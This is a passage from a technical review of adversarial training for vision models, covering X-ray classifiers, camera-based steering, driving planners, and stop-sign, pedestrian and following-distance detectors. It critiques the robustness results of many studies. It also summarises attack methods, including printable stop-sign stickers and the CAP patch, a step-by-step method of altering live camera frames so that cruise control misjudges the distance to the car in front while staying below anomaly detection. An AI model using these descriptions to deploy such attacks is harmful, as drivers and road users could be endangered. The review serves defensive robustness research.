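This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the chest X-ray test set had only 202 images and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. Such a test could easily miss a loss of a few points. They also report that adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable at recognising pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of the images in the dataset showed it.

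In a larger test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual normalisation beat standard adversarial training and came close to the ordinary network, but was slightly worse than it at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. The method therefore seems to remove most of the performance loss caused by adversarial training, and perhaps all of it when there is enough data from the same source.

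A more serious problem is that the accuracy and the robustness belong to different branches of the network. The formula uses the settings γ only with clean images and γ′ only with attacked ones, so the training never requires the clean branch to classify attacked images correctly. That branch may gain some robustness because it shares most of its weights with the other, but Han and colleagues attribute the robustness to the second set of layers.

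A hospital would have to choose a branch for each incoming image. The favourable accuracy results that Han and colleagues measured apply only to the clean branch, which lacks the protection that the training was meant to provide. The other branch has that protection. To get both the accuracy and the protection, the hospital would need to know in advance which images an attacker had altered.

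## Steering from camera images under noise, blur and colour shifts

A steering network takes one frame from a car's front camera and predicts the steering angle, with 0° meaning straight ahead. Darkness, rain or a shaking camera can change the frame greatly without changing the correct angle, so engineers can degrade a recorded frame and keep the recorded angle as its label. Mouton and colleagues trained their diagnostic classifiers on pixel noise and used blur and poor contrast only for testing. Most steering experiments instead train on ordinary camera faults, such as blur and odd colours, and then test whether a network that handles those faults also handles fog, which was absent from its training data.

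The two main studies score a network by mean accuracy. They calculate the share of frames on which the predicted angle is within 1.5°, 3°, 7.5°, 15°, 30° and 75° of the recorded angle, then average the six shares. The measure is lenient, since a network that was always 10° off would score 50%.

### Picking the worst from a short list

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, started from nine base degradations: blur, Gaussian noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. A colour shift moves every pixel value v part of the way towards the end of its range:

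$$v' = \alpha\, b + (1-\alpha)\, v$$

Here b is usually 255 to lighten the image and 0 to darken it, and α sets the strength of the change. Lightening with α = 0.2 raises a red value of 100 to 131, a much larger change than the 8 grey levels the usual L∞ budget allows.

Amounts of blur and darkening are hard to compare directly, so Shen and colleagues put all nine types of image change on one scale, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures how far two sets of images differ in the features that a pretrained image network computes. They measured how fast steering accuracy fell as FID rose, and spaced the test strengths more closely where it fell fastest. At equal FID, the steering network was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

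The training then runs as follows:

1. Make degraded copies of the whole dataset, with five strengths each for blur, noise and distortion and ten for each colour channel (five lighter, five darker). This gives 75 copies.
2. Test the current network on every copy, and for each of the nine degradations pick the copy with the lowest accuracy.
3. Train on those nine copies together with the clean dataset.
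4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network stops improving or reaches a set number of rounds.
5. Train on clean frames only, and stop if the overall accuracy on clean and degraded frames starts to fall.

This is still a min-max problem, but the "adversary" can only choose from a list. It picks one strength per degradation and applies it to every frame, whereas PGD builds a separate pattern for each image. Trying every entry always finds the worst one, while PGD can stall. It also works for degradations such as lens distortion, whose gradients are hard to compute. But complete success would only show that the network handles these 75 settings, one at a time.

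*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) describes a way to generate fog that misleads a given steering network, and reports that training on the foggy images made the network considerably more robust.

### How much the search contributed

Shen and colleagues tested their networks on seven degradations they had left out of training: motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. The table gives the average gain in mean accuracy, in percentage points, over a network trained on clean frames from SullyChen, a public driving dataset. AugMix, a standard augmentation method, layers random changes on each image.

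| Training | Clean | Base degradations | Combinations | Untrained degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| All degraded copies at once | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Worst copies | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Worst copies + frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

The full method gained 13.8 points on the untrained degradations, 58% of its gain on the trained ones. Choosing the worst copies instead of using them all, together with the final clean training, added only about one point on either, but nearly six on combinations. The frequency branch, an extra part of the network that works on the image's Fourier transform, added almost five points on untrained degradations. Most of the advantage there came from this change of architecture rather than from the adversarial search.

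The abstract's "up to 77%" improvement on unseen degradations is the best single case on a dataset from Audi, where the average gain was 32.7 points.

Shen and colleagues also propose a generalisation ratio, which divides accuracy on untrained degradations by accuracy on trained ones. Theirs is 0.829/0.884 = 0.94, but a high ratio does not show that protection transfers, because an undefended network can have one too. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) measured an undefended network on the same dataset at 67.4% on the untrained degradations and 66.2% on the base ones, a ratio of 1.02. Comparing accuracy gains over an undefended network avoids this problem.

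### AutoJoin: random strengths and a second task

AutoJoin does not use the search. It goes through 15 degradations in turn (the same nine, with lighter and darker shifts counted separately) and degrades each frame at a random strength between zero and a ceiling. Training starts on clean frames, and the ceiling rises by a tenth of its maximum after each pass in which the loss improves.

The network also gets a second task. An encoder turns the degraded frame into internal features. The steering part predicts the angle from them, while a decoder tries to rebuild the clean frame. An encoder and decoder trained in this way form a denoising autoencoder. The loss adds the two errors:

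$$L = \lambda_1\, \ell_2(x', x) + \lambda_2\, \ell_1(a_p, a_t)$$

where x′ is the rebuilt frame, x the clean one, a_p the predicted angle and a_t the recorded one. On most datasets λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10. After training, the decoder is no longer needed.

Villarreal and colleagues call their method adversarial training, but it does not search for the distortion strength that hurts the current network most. It is random augmentation with an extra task, which makes it a useful comparison for the method of Shen and colleagues. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The Honda results come from a large ResNet-50, and the other two sets of results come from a small Nvidia network.

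| Dataset and training | Clean | Trained degradations | Combinations | Untrained degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen, clean frames only | 86.2 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| SullyChen, worst copies | 87.4 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| SullyChen, AutoJoin | 89.5 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 81.9 |
| Audi, clean frames only | 78.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 59.4 |
| Audi, worst copies | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Audi, AutoJoin | 84.7 | 83.7 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
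| Honda, clean frames only | 92.9 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 69.9 |
| Honda, worst copies | 97.1 | 93.1 | 70.5 | 87.9 |
| Honda, AutoJoin | 96.5 | 94.6 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Most of the protection extended to degradations not used in training. AutoJoin's gain on these was 70% of its gain on trained degradations for SullyChen, 94% for Audi and slightly over 100% for Honda. Both methods also improved accuracy on clean frames, whereas pixel-noise training usually lowered it for medical classifiers. One likely reason is that a slightly darker road still looks like a road, so the degraded frames also work as extra training data. However, on a larger set of 100,000 Honda frames, Shen and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

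The size of the gains depends a lot on the setup. When Villarreal and colleagues reran the worst-copies method on Audi, it gained 15.9 points on degradations not used in training, about half the original gain. Their team included two of the researchers behind the method.

Combinations of degradations remained difficult even though the network had trained on every degradation in them. On SullyChen, AutoJoin's average error was 2.9° on clean frames, 3.5° on single degradations it had trained on, 5.1° on ones it had not, and 11.2° on combinations. How badly the frame is degraded seems to matter more than whether the network trained on that type of degradation. There were only six combinations, so one difficult case can change their average a lot.

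Villarreal and colleagues also removed parts of AutoJoin one at a time. Without the decoder, accuracy on SullyChen images with degradations not used in training fell only from 81.9% to 81.1%. With the decoder but only five fixed strengths, and with lighter or darker shifts chosen at random, it fell to 78.5%, the same as the worst-copies method. So choosing at random from the fixed strengths did as well as choosing the worst, and using the whole range did better than either. In the heart MRI experiments, however, searching for the worst bias field clearly beat using random ones. This may be because the MRI search could shape a new field for each scan, while the steering search could only choose among a few preset strengths.

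AutoJoin also needs less computation per pass through the data. On Honda, a pass took 131 seconds, against 164 for AugMix and 785 for the worst-copies method. These times overstate AutoJoin's advantage over the worst-copies method, which covers ten times as many frames per pass. Comparing the time each method needs to reach a given accuracy would be fairer.

### A fixed guess on Waymo

Results on a fourth dataset, from Waymo, deserve much less weight. One variant of AutoJoin, which also trained on the angles it predicted from its own rebuilt frames, had the same mean accuracy (67.70%) and average error (18.00°) on clean frames, on combined degradations and on degradations it had not trained on. This agreement suggests that the network had almost stopped using the image and predicted nearly the same angle every time.

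Even so, the variant had the highest mean accuracy of any network that Villarreal and colleagues tested on Waymo, where standard AutoJoin scored 64.9% on clean frames. They considered this a success. But if the variant was guessing, a network can get a good and perfectly stable score on this dataset without using the camera images, and the other Waymo results are of little use for judging robustness.

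### How new are the untrained degradations?

The untrained degradations partly resemble the trained ones. Motion blur is similar to Gaussian blur, and fog whitens the picture much as a brightness shift does. Shen and colleagues chose their base degradations partly because they expected simple changes to add up to complex ones such as snow.

Villarreal and colleagues provide a partial check, because they retrained AutoJoin with some degradations left out. The table shows mean accuracy on SullyChen.

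| Degradations in training | Clean | Combinations | Untrained degradations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.5 | 64.7 | 81.9 |
| No red, green or blue shifts | 87.7 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| No blur, noise or distortion | 88.2 | 59.5 | 80.5 |
| No hue, saturation or brightness shifts | 88.3 | 50.2 | 78.9 |

A network trained only on colour shifts kept 13.1 of the 14.5 points gained on the untrained degradations, two of which are kinds of blur, so the transfer can't come mainly from Gaussian blur preparing the network for motion blur. Leaving out hue, saturation and brightness lowered performance the most, which fits the earlier finding that brightness did the most damage.

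These results are averages over 35 tests (seven degradations at five strengths each), so performance could have worsened on one of them without the average showing it. All seven degradations are simulated. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, which a uniform change to the image does not reproduce.

### Gradient attacks on the steering networks

Villarreal and colleagues also attacked the Audi networks with FGSM and PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. At that limit, FGSM lowered the undefended network's score to 50.1%, while AutoJoin scored 81.1% and the worst-copies method 77.0%. None of the steering networks had been trained on either attack.

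But this static test used attack images made on a network trained only on clean frames, so it doesn't show how AutoJoin would perform against an attacker who targets it directly. The PGD images were no more damaging than the FGSM ones, leaving the undefended network at 51.1%. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM's single step within the same limit, so the search was probably weak.

### From worst-case noise to snow

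Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse test in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, training two driving models on worst-case noise and testing them on natural corruptions. The models, UniAD and VAD, use images from six cameras to plan a path for the next three seconds. UniAD first tracks other road users, maps the road, forecasts movement and predicts which space will be occupied, then plans the path.

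The method alters the camera images, as ordinary PGD training does, and also adds noise to the features that one stage passes to the next. It chooses all the noise to raise the model's total loss. Every 100 batches, it gives more weight to stages whose loss is falling slowly. One pass through the data took a day, so training started from an already trained model and ran for only three more passes. The table gives UniAD's average distance from the correct path, in metres.

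| Test | Undefended | FGSM training | PGD training (L∞) | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| PGD, L∞ | 2.43 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 2.31 | 1.78 |

Module-wise training gave the best result against every attack here except FGSM. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks that add noise inside the model, as the training does. Against the strongest of these, which targeted the planned path, training cut UniAD's error by 58%, or 3.49 m, but still left an error of about 2.5 m. An attacker would need access to the car's software to carry out this attack, however.

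The six natural corruptions were contrast changes, frost, snow, spatter, Gaussian noise and shot noise (the grain that appears when a sensor collects little light). Module-wise training reduced the average planning error by 0.15 m and did better than the other kinds of adversarial training. So training against worst-case noise gave some protection against weather too, although Gaussian and shot noise are themselves pixel noise and may account for much of the gain.

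The same training also raised UniAD's error on clean images by 0.20 m, which is more than the 0.15 m gain. If that gain is measured against undefended UniAD, the camera images would have to be corrupted more than about 57% of the time for the training to lower the average error. A carmaker worried only about weather would do better with the degradation training described above, which usually improved clean accuracy as well.

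The results for VAD are harder to believe. Training raised its error on clean images from 0.73 to 1.08 m, while its error under the L∞ PGD attack fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 m. The trained model therefore had a lower error under attack than without one, which should not happen if the attack is effective. In the CARLA driving simulator, a single noise pattern applied to every frame lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After training, the score under attack was 35.4 according to the paper's table, which is an almost full recovery, but 26.9 according to its text, which is hardly any.

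### Newer driving models

End-to-end driving models are still sensitive to ordinary camera faults. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that strong Gaussian noise lowered the DiffusionDrive model's overall driving score from 88.0 to 78.1 out of 100. The paper proposes letting a model adapt to conditions as it meets them instead of preparing it in advance. Across six models in heavy fog, adaptation recovered an average of 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. Under brightness changes, the figures were 24.7% and 32.2%. Measuring only angles or distances can therefore give the wrong idea of how much safer a car has become.

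Tests on single frames also don't show what happens when errors build up over a drive. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a simulated car completed all its runs on clean images and 86% under Gaussian noise. In the successful runs, average jitter still rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

Few recent studies train on one condition and test on another. *RoCA* (2025) comes close, with a training method meant to help driving models move between settings. Without adaptation to degraded images, the method lowered the collision rate under motion blur from 0.369% to 0.208%, but in low light only from 0.145% to 0.129%. The method isn't adversarial training, so this uneven protection is better evidence of what to expect under untrained conditions than of the value of a worst-case search.

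*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a model trained on a set of camera and LiDAR faults. The tests include stronger faults than any in training, as well as random masks and elliptical blockages that match none of the training faults. This is a better design than repeating the training faults, but according to the paper, such tests don't establish robustness to unfamiliar conditions on real roads.

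*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests a vision-language driving model in fog and rain, but only after adapting it on part of the test data, so the weather is no longer new to the model. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares ordinary augmentation of traffic-sign images with training on snow and rain from a learned generator, with and without an adversarial search. In the steering experiments, such a generator could replace the crude whitening and blurring with more realistic weather.

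### DRIVE-C and the missing experiment

Public sets of degraded driving images make it easier to compare methods. *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced DriverAttention-C, which applies six corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, to data on where drivers look. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) offers more control. It applies 12 degradations at five strengths to each of ten short clips filmed from a car in Michigan, producing 600 degraded versions. The degradations include rain, fog, glare, sensor noise and a partly blocked lens.

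The layout of the DRIVE-C dataset would suit a full transfer table, but nobody had published one for it when it came out in May 2026. Aher states that no publication had used the dataset. The only baseline is a network that estimates how badly the camera image has deteriorated. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the true values (r = 0.34), and for sensor noise the correlation was slightly negative.

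DRIVE-C also has no recorded steering angles, so researchers would have to train on another dataset and apply the same degradations there. They could then use DRIVE-C to measure how far the predicted angle moves between a clean frame and its degraded copy, since the two line up pixel for pixel. This would show whether the prediction is stable but not whether it is right, so a network that always predicted the same angle would get a perfect score. The official split also puts all three night scenes in the test half, so a network tuned on the other half could do badly there because of the darkness and not because the degradation was new.

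## Stop signs and following distance: every training attack tested on the others

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained two driving models on one attack at a time and tested each retrained model on the other attacks. This came closer to a full transfer table than the steering studies did. The group is from Louisiana State University and is not the one behind the heart MRI experiments.

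One model is YOLOv8, a widely used network that draws a box around each object it finds. Chen and colleagues set it to detect only stop signs. The other is Supercombo, the network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Supercombo's outputs include an estimate of the distance to the car in front, which OpenPilot's cruise control uses to choose a speed. If an attacker makes the car in front look further away, the cruise control may accelerate towards it.

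Both models were tested against Gaussian noise, FGSM and Auto-PGD (the improved PGD from AutoAttack). The fourth attack depended on the model, with printed stickers for the sign detector and a patch on the car in front for the distance model.

### Stickers for a sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) introduced the sticker attack, called Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2. It searches for a pattern δ that someone could print and stick on a real sign:

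$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

The mask M_x confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss J over photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and T_i fits the pattern to each photograph. A low J means the network f gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer, y*.

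In the original experiments, black and white stickers made a classifier misread a real stop sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. A classifier only has to name a sign that already fills the picture, while a detector also has to find it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

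### A patch on the car in front

The distance attack, CAP, comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. Their attacker can alter live camera frames, for example through malware in a software update. The attack solves

$$\max_{\Delta_t}\;\Big[\sum_{i} s_i \;-\; \lambda\,\|\Delta_t\|\Big]$$

where Δ_t is the change to the current frame and s_i is the slope, at the i-th point, of a smooth curve fitted to the predicted distances to the car in front. Raising the slope makes the gap appear to shrink more slowly, or even to grow, while the term with λ keeps the change small. Zhou and colleagues used the slope of the curve instead of the distance itself because a sudden jump in distance might trigger an anomaly detector.

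For each frame, the attack goes through the following steps:

1. Find the car in front with an object detector and draw a box around it.
2. Work out which pixels in the box most affect the predicted distance, and leave the others alone.
3. Adjust those pixels to make the gap appear larger, keeping the change within the noise range that the car's sensor-fusion filter expects.
4. When the next frame arrives, move and resize the existing patch to fit the car's new position, then continue the search from there.

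Step 4 matters because a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, which leaves too little time for a new search. In a driving simulator, the attack caused hazards in every run of four high-risk scenarios. With emergency braking and a simulated driver who could intervene, it still succeeded 82.6% of the time.

### How the table was made

For each attack, Chen and colleagues prepared 416 altered stop-sign images or 9,600 altered video frames. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested it on the sets from the other three attacks. They also trained a copy on a mixture containing a quarter of each set (104 images or 2,400 frames per attack) and made a mixed test set from a different quarter of each.

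The paper gives the usual min-max formula, but the altered images were made before retraining started, so the attack didn't adapt during training and the test was static.

Chen and colleagues also don't describe a separate group of photographs for testing. If the four sets are altered versions of the same 416 photographs, which seems likely, each detector was retrained on the test signs and their correct boxes under a different disturbance, which would raise its scores.

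### Results for stop signs

The main score is mAP50, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. It combines precision, the share of reported signs that are correct, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. The table gives mAP50 in per cent, with recall at a single threshold in brackets. A dash marks a pairing that Chen and colleagues don't report.

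| Training | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.49 (63.06) | 72.65 (61.04) | 95.09 (89.34) | 88.97 (83.77) |
| Gaussian noise | – | 89.27 (93.69) | 95.62 (98.20) | 83.98 (85.59) |
| FGSM | 94.46 (98.60) | – | 95.13 (98.39) | 87.83 (87.61) |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85 (98.65) | 85.60 (87.61) | – | 85.61 (84.40) |
| Stickers | 55.13 (54.50) | 40.78 (60.40) | 88.13 (87.56) | – |
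| Mixture | 90.57 (96.70) | 88.63 (95.19) | 87.90 (97.64) | 81.95 (88.96) |

Sticker training made the detector much worse against noise. Its mAP50 fell by 32 points under FGSM and 15 points under Gaussian noise. Under FGSM it found about as many signs as the undefended detector, but its precision dropped from 89.74% to 67.01%, so about a third of the signs it reported were wrong. Under Gaussian noise, the drop came mostly from missing more signs.

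This is the most credible result in the table, because the weaknesses of the design should have helped the retrained detector. Any earlier exposure to the test photographs should have raised its scores, and a new attack computed on its own weights, using FGSM or a stronger method, would probably have produced even lower scores than those reported.

Chen and colleagues explain the fall as overfitting to the sticker pattern. That may be right, but the harm also depends on how the detector learns from the stickers. When the team used the same sticker images for contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give two altered versions of one image similar internal features, the detector scored 79.01% under Gaussian noise and 75.74% under FGSM, both higher than the undefended detector's scores.

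The missing result for the sticker-trained detector against stickers would help show whether the retraining exchanged one kind of protection for another or went wrong. The detector scored 88.13% under Auto-PGD, an attack that hardly affected the undefended detector, which suggests that it still worked reasonably well on nearly clean images.

### The weak Auto-PGD attack

Training on any of the three kinds of noise protected the detector against the other two, or at least did no harm. Gaussian training, for example, raised mAP50 under FGSM from 72.65% to 89.27%. However, the Auto-PGD results raise doubts about whether protection against noise transfers well.

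Auto-PGD is normally a much stronger attack than random noise of the same size, but here the undefended detector kept 95.09% under Auto-PGD and only 70.49% under Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect on a detector with only one class, which is plausible because the original attack tries to change an object's class. The noise may also have been larger than the Auto-PGD perturbation, but they report neither the standard deviation of the noise nor the budget ε of the gradient attacks.

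The Auto-PGD column is nearly useless as a test of robustness because the attack barely reduced the detector's accuracy, leaving little to recover. Yet the Auto-PGD row, which shows the results of training on these images, contains the best score in the table, 98.85% under Gaussian noise, a gain of 28 points. The worst-case search is unlikely to explain this gain if it found almost nothing harmful. Extra training on the same stop signs might have helped just as much, and Chen and colleagues could have checked this by retraining another copy of the detector on the 416 unaltered images.

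Median blurring, a simple filter, also did about as well as the training. It raised mAP50 to 94.64% under Gaussian noise and 85.49% under FGSM without retraining. Mixed training was better only under FGSM, by about three points. The filter added roughly 20 milliseconds per image, while the retrained detector needed no extra time.

### Did noise training weaken the detector against stickers?

Every kind of training in the table lowered mAP50 under stickers by 1 to 7 points but raised recall. This can happen when a detector finds more signs but also reports more false ones, and precision did fall slightly in all four cases.

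Some of the figures are inconsistent. After mixed training, the detector had a precision of 97.88% and a recall of 88.96% under stickers. For a single class, mAP50 is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the usual calculation assigns at least that precision to every lower recall. The mAP50 should therefore be at least 0.9788 × 0.8896, or about 87%, but the table lists 81.95%.

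Nine of the 16 scores for retrained detectors fall below this minimum, some only slightly, while none of the undefended scores do. Chen and colleagues may have calculated precision and recall differently from mAP50. The large loss from sticker training passes the check, but the apparent 7-point loss under stickers after mixed training could be only 2 points or none. I would treat noise training as no help against stickers, but I wouldn't conclude that it did harm.

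The inconsistency also makes mixed training hard to judge. In the published mAP50 figures, FGSM training alone scored higher than mixed training on all three attacks it was tested against, including stickers, which only the mixed training had included.

### Results for following distance

The distance results look much better. The table gives the average error in metres when the car in front is within 20 m. A positive error means the model overestimates the distance.

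| Training | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Patch (CAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | −0.06 | – | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | −0.09 | 2.92 | – | 6.50 |
| Patch (CAP) | 0.18 | 3.31 | 7.78 | – |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

Under Auto-PGD, the undefended model's error was 34.45 m, so it would place a car 15 m ahead at almost 50 m. Patch training cut the error to 7.78 m and mixed training to 5.84 m, but both are still serious errors for a car that close.

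Patch training transferred much better than sticker training partly because the distance attacks had more in common than a sticker and noise across a photograph do. All four distance attacks changed only the area around the car in front, and three of them used a search to increase the same number. Going from CAP to Auto-PGD is therefore more like changing the search algorithm than changing the type of perturbation.

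The Gaussian row suggests another, less encouraging reason. Random noise moved the undefended model's estimate by only 0.30 m, so training on it should resemble training on clean frames. Yet this training cut the Auto-PGD error by 78%, slightly more than patch training did and far more than FGSM training. It seems likely that almost any retraining changed the weights enough to weaken attack frames made for the old model. As the linear classifier showed earlier, a model can resist old attack images without being any harder to attack with new ones.

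Image processing supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues randomly resized and padded the frames and added noise, the Auto-PGD error within 20 m fell to 5.04 m without retraining. The attack frames were evidently fragile, but an attacker who knew about the defence could design new ones to get around it.

Another problem is that the error measure is a signed average, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. A model that was 20 m too high on half the frames and 20 m too low on the rest would have an average error of zero. In the attack evaluation, Chen and colleagues also measured error against the model's own predictions on clean frames instead of the true distance. If they did the same after retraining, a model that gave the same distance for every frame would have zero error. They report no results on clean frames for the retrained models, which could have ruled this out.

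### An error of −43 metres

At 60 to 80 m, the model with mixed training had an average error of −43.04 m under Gaussian noise. With that error, a car 70 m ahead would appear only 27 m away, which could make the cruise control brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that mixed training improves accuracy at short range but reduces it at long range.

The rest of the row doesn't support that explanation:

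| At 60 to 80 m | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Patch (CAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.14 | 4.65 | 8.49 | 6.83 |
| Mixture | −43.04 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 0.79 |

Mixed training reduced the long-range error under the other three attacks, which suggests that it did not damage the model's long-range vision in general. The mixture also included 2,400 frames with Gaussian noise, so the model had seen this kind of disturbance in training. No other retrained model had an average error above about 7 m at this range.

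A misprint or a few extreme predictions would be a simpler explanation. The figure is still possible, since random resizing and padding of noisy frames produced an average error of −24.18 m at the same range. Until somebody repeats the test, the figure is a reason to check long-range predictions after mixed training, but not good evidence of a trade-off between near and far accuracy.

### New patches for each retrained detector

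Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, ran the kind of adaptive test the Louisiana study lacks. In each of five rounds, they optimised new person-hiding patches against the current YOLOv10 detector and then retrained the detector on them.

Every retrained detector resisted the first patch better than the original detector did. But when each round used one new patch, patches made for the retrained detectors did much more damage on average than the first patch, so Bayer and colleagues would have overestimated the defence if they had tested only the first patch. Using three new patches per round helped, although a detector trained only on the latest patches lost some of its resistance to those from the round before. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this.

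Adversarial training had almost no effect on average precision on ordinary images, which stayed between 0.58 and 0.59, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough on its own against an attacker who keeps adapting. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a broader benchmark of 11 patch defences, also found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing methods.

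### From stop signs to people and cars

No one seems to have directly replicated the Louisiana experiment, but a few later studies have comparable tables. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and tested it on patches for other objects. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that the detector missed the object, misclassified it or drew its box in the wrong place.

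| Object and patch | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |

The training worked well for stop signs and helped somewhat for traffic lights and cars. It did not help for people, and the square patch became slightly more effective. So even against the same type of attack, protection may depend on the object that carries the patch. The training also lowered mAP50 on clean images from 56.2% to 53.9%.

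RP2 succeeded on 70.1% of stop signs here, so detectors are evidently not immune to it, although it hardly affected the undefended detector in the Louisiana study. One likely difference is that Wu and colleagues' attacks directly reduce the detector's confidence that an object is present, while the formula Chen and colleagues give is meant to change the object's class. The Louisiana sticker column may therefore understate what a well-designed sticker can do.

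The last column shows Wu and colleagues' own defence, which doesn't use adversarial training. For each camera frame, it generates a varied set of detectors, scrambles the pixels differently for each detector, and combines their results. It trains only on clean images, which may explain why its protection varies less from one object to another.

Wu and colleagues made all the patches in this table for the undefended detector, so this too was a static test. When they attacked AdROD adaptively, using knowledge of how it generated detectors, the success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. They report no adaptive test of the adversarially trained detector, so such an attack could succeed against it much more often than the 15.3% measured here.

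The tests also included semi-transparent patterns that covered a whole stop sign. At up to 30% opacity, AdROD beat the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches. At higher opacity, every detector did badly. A detector trained on patches for people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop-sign patches, since both the object and the type of pattern were new to it.

### From pixel noise to printed clothing

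*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether noise training protects against printed patterns, because it computes the attacks against each defended detector. It tests Faster R-CNN on a patch that a person could carry and on two kinds of clothing that hide the wearer from the detector. The table gives AP50, which is mAP50 for a single class, in per cent.

| Training | Printed patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
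|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pixel noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and pixel noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training only on patches gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing and none against the printed patch. Training on worst-case pixel noise helped against all three attacks, although such noise can't be printed on a shirt. PBCAT, which combines both kinds of training and concentrates the patches where the detector is most sensitive, gave the most protection.

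Both Li and colleagues' study and the Louisiana study show that training on a local pattern can give very narrow protection. Noise training did not help against stickers in the Louisiana study, but it raised AP50 under the printed patch by 19 points in Li and colleagues' study. The latter result is more informative because Li and colleagues used a stronger form of noise training, recomputing the perturbation as the detector changed.

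But it didn't hold for every detector. With FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, noise training lowered AP50 under the printed patch from 53.9% to 29.9%, though it still helped against both kinds of clothing. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, noise training raised AP50 under the printed patch from 2.4% to 23.5%, but AP50 stayed at or near zero for clothing. So a carmaker can't assume that a transfer result for one detector will hold for another, even with the same kind of training and attacks.

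## Adversarial objects and false points in LiDAR detection

Stickers and printed patches fool a camera with colour, but a LiDAR unit measures distance, so an attacker has to change the shape of something in the scene or interfere with the laser pulses. Researchers have retrained detectors against both kinds of attack, and the retraining has worked much better against adversarial objects than against false points.

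### How a LiDAR unit builds a point cloud

A LiDAR unit fires laser pulses at fixed horizontal and vertical angles and times their reflections. Because the light travels out and back, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light and t the time until the pulse returns. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has hit something about 15 m away. The angle and distance together give one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud, in which a detector draws three-dimensional boxes around cars and other objects.

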